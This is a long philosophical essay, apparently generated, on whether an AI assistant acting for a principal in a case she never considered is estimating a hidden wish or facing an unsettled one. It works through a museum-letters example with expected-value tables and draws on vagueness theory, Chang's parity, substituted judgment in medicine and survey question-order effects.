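# Unknown or unsettled: how an AI assistant should treat a wish its principal never formed

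## An assistant, its principal and a case nobody considered

An AI assistant is a computer program that carries out tasks people give it in ordinary language. Many assistants now send email, book travel, edit files and spend money, often with nobody watching each step. Such an assistant will at some point face a choice that its instructions don't cover and that the person it works for has never thought about. The usual advice is to do what that person would have wanted. There may be a fact about what she would have wanted, which the assistant doesn't know but can try to estimate. Or there may be no such fact until somebody settles the matter, in which case the assistant has nothing to estimate.

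### Assistants and principals

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, defines the assistant as the entity that a user or developer interacts with. The word "agent" is more common for systems that work with less supervision. Such a system acts through tools, which are other programs it can call, and OpenAI asks for extra care where a tool has effects that are hard or impossible to reverse. Its two examples are deleting a file and sending an email. An assistant can accept an offer or give something away by email, even though sending one may look harmless.

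A principal is the person on whose behalf an assistant acts. AI developers borrowed the term from law and economics. In the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law on people who act for others, agency arises when a principal agrees that an agent will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the conduct the company wants from its Claude models, uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. People whose interests Claude should only take into account, such as the other side in a negotiation, are not principals. Claude can have several principals at once (Anthropic, businesses that build on its models, and users), but the problem of the unformed wish arises even with one.

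The legal comparison has limits, since the Restatement's definition concerns one person acting for another and an AI system is not a legal person. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai find that the technical idea of an agent matches the legal one only in some respects. They find that both fields recognize that agents work from under-specified instructions.

### Why instructions run out

In economics, a complete contingent contract is an enforceable agreement that fixes what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Under such a contract, the agent's incentives would match the principal's aims exactly. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare this contract with the specification of an AI system's goals, and argue that people are routinely unable to write either. People cannot predict, or even imagine, every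 situation that may come up, and they may be unable to work out the best action in the situations they do imagine. Some situations are hard to describe clearly, and thinking through remote possibilities and writing them down may not be worth the effort. People also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and prefer to decide then.

An agreement that looks complete can still fail to cover some cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the words cover neither event. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to large language models, which underlie present-day assistants, because a complete contract with one would have to define the best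 action and a reward for every pair of input and output, which nobody can do. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI compares its own rules to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs interpretation and rulings as cases arise.

Most gaps do little damage because people fill them without noticing. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and by the time the work starts, a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around this one anyway. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that she reads into the contract an implied term against breaking things, drawn from law and custom. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such term and will knock the vase over.

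The employer never considered the vase, but nearly anyone in his place would give the same answer, so there is little reason to worry about what he "really" wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then make the case harder by supposing that the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, or that the vase is sacred to the patients who need that equipment. Common custom doesn't settle such cases, and neither does assuming that the principal resembles other people. OpenAI tells its models to presume, unless there are signs otherwise, that a user has the goals of an average, reasonable human being. This works well in the original vase case but badly for any question on which average, reasonable people disagree.

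An unconsidered case is a situation that the principal never thought about and gave no instruction for. If she has a firm view but failed to mention it, the wish exists and the assistant doesn't know it, which is an ordinary problem of communication. In an unconsidered case, she has no view to communicate. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, expects advanced systems to meet such cases often, since they may act too fast for continuous direction and would have to decide "without explicit instructions or well-formed intentions from a human operator". He refers to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intentions are parts of larger plans and that plans are typically partial, with people fixing the outline and filling in the rest when they need to. An assistant that works ahead of its principal will therefore reach parts of the plan that she has not yet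 filled in.

### The appeal to what she would have wanted

Gabriel sets out several possible targets for an AI system, and they show why people turn to "do what she would have wanted" when a principal never considered a case. The system could follow the principal's instructions, but in an unconsidered case there are none. It could follow the intention behind her instructions, but this gives little help if that intention never covered the subject. It could infer her preferences from her behaviour, but Gabriel notes that these revealed preferences are reliable only for choices people actually face, and are hard to model for situations that seldom occur. Another target on his list is what she would want if she were rational and informed. This target requires only a supposition about her, so it is available even when she has said, meant or done nothing about the case.

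For most everyday purposes, the assistant need only suppose that Mara had considered the question, which is a weaker supposition than that she was wiser or perfectly informed. Her hypothetical wish about a case she never considered is what she would have wanted if she had considered it.

Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wishes it to act that way. Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, reading requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and without assuming too much about what they "really" want. Both standards suit a principal who has a wish, but when she has none, it is natural to substitute a hypothetical wish and easy to do so without noticing.

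In the forum post *Alignment*, Trott proposes giving a future superhuman system a single goal in plain words: to do what a chosen person would have wanted it to do after considering the matter carefully for a while. In several replies, commenters doubt that this picks out one answer. One collects earlier objections, including that a person's conclusions on reflection may depend on her mood when she hears an argument, or on the path she takes to reach them. Another agrees that there may be no single best answer, but thinks that a good outcome would not require one. The exchange is informal and concerns the fate of the world, but the same doubt applies to the much smaller question of what an assistant's principal would have wanted in a case nobody considered.

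### The letters case

Mara has told her AI assistant to handle her correspondence. One evening a museum writes to ask for her late grandmother's letters and needs an answer by midnight. Mara has left no instruction about the letters and has never thought about whether to give them away. In the main version of the case, the assistant cannot reach her before midnight. In a variant, it can reach her, but doing so would mildly inconvenience her, for example by interrupting her evening.

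The assistant can donate the letters, decline the request, or lend them for a year. Not answering by midnight amounts to declining. One might object that an instruction to handle correspondence hardly covers giving away family papers. In practice that objection would often settle the matter, because OpenAI requires its models to keep within an agreed scope of autonomy and to seek approval before going beyond it, even when the further step seems to be in the user's interest. This case therefore assumes that Mara's instruction covers all three answers, which leaves the question of what the assistant should do with its authority.

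How good each answer is depends on what Mara would want. In the example, she could want the museum to have the letters or want them to stay with her.

| The assistant's answer | If she would want the letters given | If she would want the letters kept |
|---|---|---|
| Donate | +10 | −10 |
| Decline | −4 | +6 |
| Lend for a year | +5 | +3 |

Each column scores the same three answers against one possible wish, so the table is best read downwards. If Mara would want the letters given, donating is best and declining is a moderate loss, since she still has the letters and could offer them later. If she would want them kept, declining is right and donating is the worst answer. A loan comes second in both columns because the museum gets the letters for a time and then returns them.

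These scores are utilities, numbers that represent how good an outcome is according to someone's preferences. The size of the gaps between them matters as well as their order. In the first column, moving from declining to lending gains nine points and moving from lending to donating gains five, so the first step is worth nearly twice the second. The numbers are stipulated for the example, not measured from Mara's actual preferences. The example also assumes that a point is worth the same in both columns, because the standard method of choosing under uncertainty adds scores across columns.

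That method needs one more ingredient, a probability, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely something is. Zero means that it is certainly false and 1 that it is certainly true. Suppose the assistant finds the two candidate wishes equally likely and puts the probability that Mara would want the letters given at 0.5. To get the expected value of an answer, it multiplies each score by the probability of its column and adds the results:

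The expected value of donating is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, that of declining is 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 6 = 1, and that of lending is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.

An expected value is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Lending the letters has an expected value of 4, even though the actual result will score either 5 or 3. Choosing the action with the highest expected value is standard in the field. Gabriel notes that some AI researchers even include maximising expected utility in their definition of an ideal artificial agent, and an assistant built on that definition would lend the letters.

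### What the two columns stand for

Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic. The doubt concerns the 0.5, and whether there is anything for it to be the probability of.

On what may be called the estimation view, exactly one column is correct. Mara would have decided one way if she had considered the museum's request, and the assistant doesn't know which. On the no-answer view, both columns would remain open even to an assistant that knew everything about Mara. She might have said yes after visiting the museum and no after rereading the letters, and neither answer has a better claim to be hers.

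Contract theory accommodates both pictures. A court that reads an implied term about vases into an agreement to carry boxes treats the gap as already filled by the parties' shared background. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe work on property rights that starts from the idea that somebody must have the authority to decide what happens when a contract doesn't specify it. That authority can be used well or badly even if there was no answer to find.

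Current guidance for AI systems tends to treat unknown and unsettled wishes alike. When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI tells the assistant to give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. The advice is the same whether the user has an intent the assistant cannot see or never formed one. It may be good advice in both cases, but that would need to be shown, and at least four of the assistant's decisions in the letters case depend on it.

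If the assistant can reach Mara, it has to decide whether asking is worth interrupting her. The value of her reply may depend on whether she would be reporting a wish she in some sense already had or making up her mind on the spot. If it cannot reach her, it can consider the loan. Lending seems to protect against picking the wrong column, but it is not obvious what it protects against if neither column is wrong.

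The assistant might instead follow a standing rule to take the cautious option whenever it doesn't know what its principal wants. OpenAI leans this way for systems that act in the world, telling them to keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low. Anthropic warns that unhelpfulness is never "trivially safe", and declining loses four points in the first column. The size of that loss is a separate question from whether caution can be justified when there is no hidden wish to protect.

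In the message Mara finds in the morning, the assistant could write that it lent the letters because it thought she would have wanted that, or it could write that she had no view and that it made the choice itself.

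## A hidden wish and an unsettled wish defined

Both views can start from the same list of candidate wishes and the same table of scores. On the estimation view, only one candidate is correct, and the assistant divides its probability among them. If it found an old message in which Mara complained that museums bury things in basements, it should lower the probability that she would want the letters given to one. With complete knowledge of her, it would assign a probability of 1 to the correct candidate and 0 to the rest.

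On the no-answer view, several candidates would remain even then. The terms for describing this come from the philosophy of vagueness, which studies words with borderline cases, such as "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the question. A sharpening is one admissible way to settle it, such as drawing the line at a particular number of hairs. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, calls a claim determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, determinately false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

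Many candidates are not admissible. Williams discards any candidate that counts one borderline colour patch as red but not a patch that is even redder. The assistant can likewise discard a candidate on which Mara would give the letters away for nothing but refuse if the museum also offered her family free copies. If everything about her life suggests she would oppose destroying the letters, the assistant can discard every candidate on which she would want them burned. "Mara would not want the letters burned" is then determinately true, although she never considered that question either. On the no-answer view, there can therefore be many facts about what a person would have wanted, but those facts do not always narrow the candidates down to one.

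### True as a whole, unsettled in each half

The sentence "Either Mara would want the letters given or she would not" is true on every sharpening, because the first half is true on any sharpening where she would want them given and the second half is true on any where she would not. The sentence is therefore determinately true. But each half is true on some sharpenings and false on others, so each half is indeterminate.

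The sentence "Mara would either want the letters given or not" is true on both views, but it can be determinately true without either half being determinately true. An assistant could easily miss this and conclude that one half must be the answer and that its job is to find out which. That conclusion follows only on the estimation view.

Philosophers disagree about whether an indeterminate claim is untrue. Fine argues in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* that it is neither true nor false, because one could make it more precise so that it comes out true or so that it comes out false, and making a sentence more precise should not change a truth-value it already has. Williams leaves this open, and the definitions work either way.

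He also allows for degrees of truth, which can be confused with probabilities. A claim's degree of truth is the share of sharpenings on which it is true. If the letters case has two sharpenings, and "Mara would want the letters given" is true on one of them, the claim is true to degree 0.5. Degrees of truth obey the same arithmetic as probabilities, and an assistant's records might show 0.5 for either. On the estimation view, 0.5 is the assistant's confidence about a fact, whereas a degree of truth of 0.5 means that half the ways of settling the question make the claim true.

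### The two Cabinets

Williams uses a story from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen to show why the difference matters for action. A man called Alpha enters a machine called the Cabinet, which disrupts his body and mind, and a person whom the onlookers name Omega comes out. When the dials are in a certain position, the disruption is severe enough that it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that Omega is Alpha.

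Before Alpha enters, a broker offers him a small investment, perhaps $100, that will pay Omega thousands. Alpha cares only about himself, including his future. He should invest if he will be Omega, and otherwise spend the money on a few last nights of partying.

Williams calculates each score by adding up its parts. Alpha's life up to the Cabinet counts for −100, further years of life add 100, riches add 100 and a party adds 10. Investing and surviving scores −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, while rejecting the offer and not surviving scores −100 + 10 = −90.

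| Alpha's choice | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

Suppose the makers also sell a chancy Cabinet. Everyone who enters has a 50% chance of passing through unharmed. Otherwise, the Cabinet destroys them and produces someone who is definitely a different person. Alpha can average the columns. Investing is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and rejecting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so he should invest.

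In the indeterminate Cabinet, Alpha may know where every particle will end up and still have no answer to whether he will be Omega. Williams uses the same scores as before. He admits that surviving with a scrambled mind might be worth less than surviving intact, but adds details to the story so that he can keep the scores. He finds "no recipe for aggregating the rankings of the two columns". Investing ranks higher in one column and rejecting in the other, and Alpha has neither a chance nor a missing fact to weigh them by. He could weight each column by the share of sharpenings on which it applies, but he would need a reason to treat that share like a probability, and theorists of vagueness don't agree that there is one. Williams's proposals let Alpha act on one column or the other without averaging them.

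The letters case has the same two versions. In the first, Mara made a decision about the letters and wrote it in a diary, which is in a locked drawer. The assistant doesn't know what she wrote and finds both answers equally likely, so the loan's expected value of 4 is an ordinary average over what the diary might contain. In the second, she never made a decision, and there is no diary. The table is unchanged, but on the no-answer view there is no answer for the 0.5 to be the probability of, so the 4 is no longer an average over possible answers. The loan may still be a good choice, but it would need a different defence.

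The comparison has limits. Williams suspects that indeterminacy calls for different responses in different subjects, and is wary of applying a conclusion about personal survival to everything else. The cases also differ in that Mara can settle what she wants done with the letters by making up her mind, whereas Alpha cannot make himself Omega by deciding to be.

### Epistemicism

Epistemicists, who hold that all apparent indeterminacy is ignorance, would say that the two Cabinets differ much less than Williams supposes. On this view, there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, and an exact degree of disruption at which Alpha stops existing, although nobody may ever be able to find out either one. An epistemicist Alpha can therefore put a probability on being Omega and average the columns in both machines. Applied to Mara, epistemicism leads directly to the estimation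 view.

However, the estimation view doesn't need such a strong premise. Someone can accept that "bald" has real borderline cases and still think that Mara's character and history happen to determine what she would have said about the letters. Epistemicism is also of no practical help to the assistant, since the existence of a fact doesn't make it easier to act on if nobody can discover what it is.

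Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes epistemicism as a minority position in the literature on hard choices. An objection from Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, helps to explain why. Suppose you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. An epistemicist who insists that one does taste better to you, or that they are exactly equal, has to say that you could never know this fact about your own taste. That is hard to believe, because you have just tasted both drinks and you are the authority on which you like more. The objection is weaker in Mara's case because she has not considered the question at all, whereas Chang's drinker has compared the options and found neither better.

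### Indifference and the small improvement test

Having no settled wish differs from being indifferent, though one can easily be mistaken for the other. Indifference is a determinate fact about a person's preferences. If Mara were indifferent between giving and keeping, she would regard them as equally good, and the assistant could pick either without risk of disappointing her.

Philosophers and economists use the small improvement test to tell indifference from the lack of a ranking. Andersson and Hsieh, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2025), trace the idea for preferences back to Leonard Savage in 1954. Chang illustrates it with a choice between careers as a corporate lawyer and as a philosopher. Suppose neither career seems better to you, and then the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000. The legal career is now certainly better than it was, but it still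 needn't seem better than philosophy.

Wang states the reasoning in terms of preferences. Suppose the person has two options, A and B, and prefers neither to the other. Let A+ be a slightly improved version of A.

1. She prefers A+ to A.
2. If she were indifferent between A and B, anything she preferred to A she would also prefer to B. (This is one part of transitivity, the requirement that preferences fit together in a consistent order.)
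3. So if she were indifferent, she would prefer A+ to B.
4. She does not prefer A+ to B.
5. So she is not indifferent between A and B.

Her preferences are then incomplete: for this pair of options, she neither ranks one above the other nor treats them as equal.

Suppose the museum offers to copy the letters for Mara's family if she donates them, and that this adds two points to a donation regardless of what she would have wanted.

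| The assistant's answer | If she would want the letters given | If she would want the letters kept |
|---|---|---|
| Donate | +10 | −10 |
| Donate, with copies for the family | +12 | −8 |
| Decline | −4 | +6 |

Donating with copies scores higher than plain donating in both columns, so it is determinately better. It also scores higher than declining in the first column (12 to −4), but lower in the second (−8 to 6), so the copies improve the donation without settling whether to donate. Donating would beat declining in both columns only if the museum's extra offer were worth more than 16 points, the gap in the second column between plain donating (−10) and declining (+6).

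On the estimation view, the two points do make a difference. At equal probabilities, plain donating has an expected value of 0 and declining has 1. Donating with copies has 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−8) = 2, which puts it ahead of declining. Averaging always produces a complete ranking, and when two options are nearly level in such a ranking, a small bonus can reverse their order. (The loan, at 4, remains ahead of them both.)

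The table also exposes a weakness in the test. The test shows that Mara isn't indifferent, but a small improvement can fail to decide the comparison for more than one reason. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test doesn't distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy that arises because words like "better than" are vague. According to Andersson and Hsieh, when two options are incommensurable, it is false that either is better and false that they are equally good, whereas when the comparison is indeterminate, each of those claims is neither true nor false.

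Suppose Mara spent a weekend with the letters and concluded that she ranked neither option above the other and didn't think them equal. Her preferences would be incomplete, but she would have reached a definite result, which the assistant could add to its table as a third candidate wish with an estimated probability. The no-answer view is about a person who hasn't thought the matter through. In the unsettled case, nothing determines whether Mara would have reached that result, decided to give the letters or decided to keep them.

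### Parity between the options

Chang argues that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this relation parity, and adds it to the three that most people assume are the only possibilities (better, worse and equally good). Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they differ too much to be exactly equal.

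To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are still comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks a small change in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable. She works back up the series one sculptor at a time and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

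The argument looks worryingly like the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap one at a time, and Chang spends much of the paper arguing that parity is not just vagueness. She imagines two people, Jack and Jill, who know all the relevant facts and must sort items into piles. If Jack puts a borderline man in the "bald" pile and Jill puts him in the "not bald" pile, they have nothing to argue about, since either could have tossed a coin. But if they disagree about whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, they do have something to argue about, and a coin toss would be out of place. Andersson and Hsieh describe a rival camp that explains all such cases as vagueness, partly to avoid adding a new relation to the list.

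Parity is a relation between options, while an unsettled wish is a condition of a person, and either can occur without the other. Giving the letters to the public and keeping them in the family may be on a par even if Mara made up her mind years ago. Keeping them may also be clearly better, for example because the museum is about to go bankrupt, even if it is unsettled what Mara would have wanted after reading the museum's charming message.

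The distinction affects whether the assistant may choose at random. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang holds that a coin toss is never permissible when the options are on a par, but always permissible, as far as the relation between the options goes, in cases of uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy. Her earlier paper restricts the coin toss to sorting where nothing depends on the result. If a tax depended on who counts as bald, people would have good reason to argue about where to put the borderline cases. A lot also depends on what happens to Mara's letters, so the indeterminacy of her wish may not be enough to justify a coin toss. Even if there is no answer to what she would have wanted, there may still be better and worse reasons for what to do with them.

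### Wishes that change and wishes that behaviour doesn't reveal

Mara's wish might also look unsettled because it changes. Suppose she would have said yes to the museum in spring and no in autumn, after her mother died. Her wish has a definite answer on each date, and the difficulty is deciding which date counts. This problem is familiar in medicine. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites research on changing treatment preferences, which found that people were more likely to change their minds about decisions they had never put in writing. An assistant has the same difficulty because it needs a hypothetical wish exactly when its principal has left nothing in writing.

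*Paediatric Preference Prediction* discusses decisions for children, who have not yet formed adult preferences. It separates two questions about the future adult: what that adult would decide if present now, and which decision that adult would later be glad of or regret. Similarly, Mara might refuse to donate the letters to the museum tonight, yet be glad a year after a donation that they had gone there. Both answers could be determinate, but an assistant that confused the two questions would find conflicting evidence and might wrongly conclude that she had no wish.

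A person can also have a wish that their actions don't clearly reveal. Suppose two archives have written to Mara about other family papers and she never replied to either. She may want to keep everything in the family, or she may be glad to give papers away but bad at answering mail. More unanswered letters wouldn't help the assistant decide between these explanations unless it already knew how reliably Mara acts on what she wants. One explanation may still be correct, so failing to find out what she wants, even after a long search, doesn't show that she has no wish.

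An assistant can just as easily make the opposite mistake and infer a wish that the person never formed. Wang points out that revealed preference theory in economics, which infers preferences from choices, assumes that preferences are complete, so it cannot represent a person who has no ranking. If Mara once picked arbitrarily between an archive and a cardboard box in the attic, an assistant built on this theory would record a preference she never had.

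### A loose question or an unformed person

When a wish is unsettled, the problem may be the question. Medical ethicists have examined this closely because doctors and relatives often decide for patients who cannot decide for themselves. Under the substituted judgment standard, the person deciding should make the choice the patient would have made if competent. In *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, Broström (2007) traces the standard to nineteenth-century property cases. A relative would ask for a share of the spare income of someone who had lost the capacity to decide, and the court would consider whether that person would have given it away if of sound mind. Some courts considered what any reasonable person would have done, and others what this particular person would have done, so they were already answering different questions under the same name.

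Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) argue in *What the patient would have decided* that the standard is "indeterminate in content". This objection is more basic than the usual one, that nobody can know what the patient would have decided. The standard specifies that the imagined patient is competent but not how competent, and it leaves open her mood, her beliefs and the circumstances in which she decides. One could imagine her as she was when last competent, as she was when most capable, acting in character, or deciding under ideal conditions that she never had. Broström notes that these may lead to different decisions.

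*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends one way of filling the gap. It argues that a proposed tool for predicting the preferences of incapacitated patients should look for treatments that fit a patient's deeper values, even where she would have chosen otherwise. For example, if a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse an intravenous drug, the tool should disregard that fear. This approach makes the question more precise, but only by choosing one version of it over another.

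Mara is competent and simply hasn't been consulted, so the degree of competence hardly matters, but the other gaps remain. She might say no if she read the museum's message on her phone at the end of a long day, and yes if she visited the reading room first. Once the conditions are specified, the question of what she would say could have a definite answer. Until then, "what Mara would have wanted" could refer to either answer. The assistant can remove this ambiguity by fixing the conditions, but it needs a reason for its choice. Broström suggests that the reason should come from why anyone cares about the hypothetical decision. There is a strong case for using the answer Mara would give when tired if the point is to give her her own say, and for using the answer she would give when rested and informed if the point is to serve her interests.

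Even when the conditions are specified in detail, a wish may remain unsettled. Suppose the question is what Mara would say at half past ten tonight, at home and unhurried, having reread the letters last week. Her answer may depend on how she would weigh her grandmother's privacy against the letters' value to historians. She has never weighed anything like that, and her past opinions and habits may fit one weighting as well as another. A defender of the estimation view will reply that something in her would have tipped the balance at half past ten, and that the assistant is trying to estimate the result. An opponent can accept that something would have tipped it but deny that the result was her wish beforehand.

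Williams does not assume that indeterminacy comes from language or from the world, so his definitions cover both sources. The sharpenings are ways of completing the question when the question is loose, and ways of completing the person's values when those are unformed. An assistant can deal with a loose question by spelling it out, but doing so will not give Mara a view she doesn't have.

### Vagueness in the design of AI systems

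Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, draw a similar distinction for whole AI systems. They use "normative uncertainty" for cases where a system must learn unknown features of its environment to behave optimally, and "normative indeterminacy" for cases where the people concerned lack the prior standards or agreement that a full specification would require. They argue that much research on aligning AI with human values assumes that a precise description of those values already exists or that a machine could discover it. In other words, this research takes the estimation view for granted.

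Dobbe and colleagues then match three theories of vagueness to three habits in AI development. Epistemicism corresponds to preference learning, in which a system infers what people value from their behaviour. The theory that the world offers no basis for choosing one definition over another corresponds to refusal, the outright rejection of a system as unsuitable. The theory that a concept is only as definite as a community's agreement about it corresponds to efforts to secure equitable outcomes, such as tools that measure bias between social groups. Dobbe and colleagues consider each response partial and want developers to combine all three, with channels through which the people affected can object.

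In an earlier version of the paper, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) discuss a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition system. The American Civil Liberties Union used the system to search arrest photographs for matches with members of Congress. It returned false matches, and 40% of the wrongly matched members were people of colour. Amazon replied that the organization had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommends for such a sensitive task. Dobbe and colleagues locate the vagueness in whether "safe" should mean that the system performs as Amazon's customers agreed or that it protects the public from harm. Repeating the search at a higher threshold could show how often the system errs at that threshold, but it could not answer this question.

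The example is persuasive, but the paper matches theories to habits rather loosely. Both versions quote Mark Zuckerberg's guess that a mathematical law underlies human social relationships. The 2019 version uses the quotation to illustrate the theory that values are fuzzy, while the 2021 version uses it to illustrate epistemicism, which is close to the opposite. The later use seems right, since a hidden law is something to discover. Engineers can collect data on preferences without holding any theory of vagueness, and they could keep collecting it whichever theory were true.

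The Rekognition dispute was also unsettled for a different reason than Mara's case. Amazon and its critics each had a definite view of what safety required, and the question stayed open because they disagreed. In the letters case, only Mara's view counts, and she hasn't formed one.

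## Arguments for and against a wish that was there all along

Whether Mara had a wish about the letters before anyone asked depends partly on what people are like. Psychologists and survey researchers have found that people give different answers about what they want depending on how somebody puts the question. From this, one can argue that in some cases there was no wish to begin with:

1. On some matters, what people say they want varies with the order, wording or format of the question, even though the options stay the same.
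2. This variation is not error in reporting a wish that stays the same.
3. So on those matters, they had no wish until somebody asked.

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. The second is much harder to establish, and the conclusion also assumes that the question didn't change a wish people already had.

### Reporters from a communist country

In a 1948 experiment, 37% of Americans said that the United States should let in communist reporters to send news home. Among respondents who were first asked whether a communist country like Russia should let in American reporters, 73% said that the United States should let in communist ones. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) take these figures from Hyman and Sheatsley (1950) in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*. Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI safety, gives the answers to both questions in *Our values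 are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, but has 36% instead of 37%.

| Order of the questions | Would admit communist reporters | Would have American reporters admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Communist reporters first | 36% | 66% |
| American reporters first | 73% | 90% |

Each row describes a different group of people. If the groups were alike and nobody moved in the opposite direction, the 1950 figures imply that 37% of Americans would have admitted the communist reporters whichever question came first, 27% would have refused them either way, and the other 36% would have answered differently depending on the order.

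Armstrong calls the values of people in that last group "underdetermined". Some Americans presumably had firm views about press freedom or national security. Most, he thinks, had weaker versions of both, and the first question brought one to mind more strongly than the other. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer gave their "real" values. He adds that people are most changeable on the issues they have thought about least, which would include any case they have never considered.

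A defender of the estimation view could reply that some respondents had overlooked something they cared about. Stark and colleagues attribute the effect to a norm of evenhandedness: after thinking about one side's reporters, people notice that fairness requires treating the other side's the same way. On this account, those who heard the communist question first answered hastily, and 73% is closer to what Americans wanted all along.

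The second column makes that hard to maintain. Support for American reporters was 24 points lower among people who had already answered the communist question. By the end, both groups had considered both countries, but they still differed, because a person can be evenhanded by admitting everyone's reporters or by refusing everyone's. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, looked more closely at a later run of the experiment. Nearly everyone who would admit communist reporters also wanted American ones admitted, whatever the order. Among those who refused the communists, support for American reporters was 40% if the American question came first and about 22% if it came second. These groups were small (40 and 74 people), but the pattern suggests that people trying to be evenhanded stick to whichever answer they happened to give first.

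The effect also varies over time. Smith's counts for the later run, in 1980, work out at about 57% for communist reporters when that question came first and 76% when it came second, roughly half the original gap. Americans may have had firmer views by then, or more of them may have thought of fairness without a prompt. Stark and colleagues tested for a similar effect in surveys between 2013 and 2015, using questions about political donations by businesses and unions, and found it in the countries where people favoured one of the two groups over the other. So order matters most when people, like Mara with the letters, have mixed feelings and haven't yet brought the relevant considerations together.

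### Variation where there is a fact

Varying answers don't prove that there is no fact to report. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes a telephone survey that asked about family income in several ways. One version started at $5,000 and went up until the respondent said the family earned no more than the amount named. Another started at $25,000 and came down until the respondent said the family earned more. In the first version, 37.5% of respondents reported an income of $15,000 or more, and in the second 63.7% did. The results differed by 26 percentage points even though every family had a definite income.

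Kalton and Schuman point out that income has a true value that a researcher could, at least in theory, find from another source, such as a payslip, whereas there is no such source for an opinion. An opponent of the estimation view therefore cannot conclude from varying answers alone that there was no wish, and a defender cannot check which answer was mistaken.

The case that no wish existed is stronger when people answer questions about things they have never heard of. In one study that Kalton and Schuman cite, 30% of respondents gave opinions on two proposed laws that few of them, if any, could have known about. When interviewers offered "no opinion" as an answer, the share fell to 10% or less. Most of the original opinions evidently did not exist before the interview. Even so, some respondents may have been applying a general attitude they already had, for instance towards new laws, and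 that attitude could have been stable.

### Preferences made on the spot

The reporters experiment compared groups. Psychologists have also caught individuals contradicting themselves. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino in which gamblers chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. The safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. On average, both bets are worth the same:

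The safe bet is worth 11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 9 chips, and the long shot is worth 2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 9 chips.

The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, yet about 88% of the time they put a higher price on the long shot. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher, which psychologists call a preference reversal. Slovic's explanation is that people start from the amount they could win when they set a price, but pay more attention to the chances of winning when they choose.

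If the gamblers had stable preferences but reported them carelessly, one would expect mistakes in both directions. Theirs went overwhelmingly one way, which is evidence against random error but not against bias, since a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is still measuring a temperature. Slovic quotes a joke about three baseball umpires that Tversky and Thaler used to distinguish different views of values. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says that "they ain't nothing till I call them". The first represents the view that values exist, like body temperature, and that people report them as best they can. Slovic thinks the research best fits the third umpire's view.

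Deciding whether people gave a biased report of a preference or had no prior preference requires knowing which answer the bias affected. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced most preference reversals to people pricing the long shot too high relative to their choices. Slovic points out that this doesn't mean the choices showed what people truly preferred. The mismatch would look the same if the choices were at fault.

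Some economists eventually made the reversals disappear by using markets in which people faced the same kind of decision repeatedly, got feedback and were harshly penalized for inconsistency. Perhaps practice helped the participants see what they had wanted all along. Or perhaps they became consistent to avoid the penalties, and could as easily have settled on some other consistent pattern. Either way, the result is little help to an assistant in the letters case, because Mara will decide about the letters only once, without a market to correct her choice.

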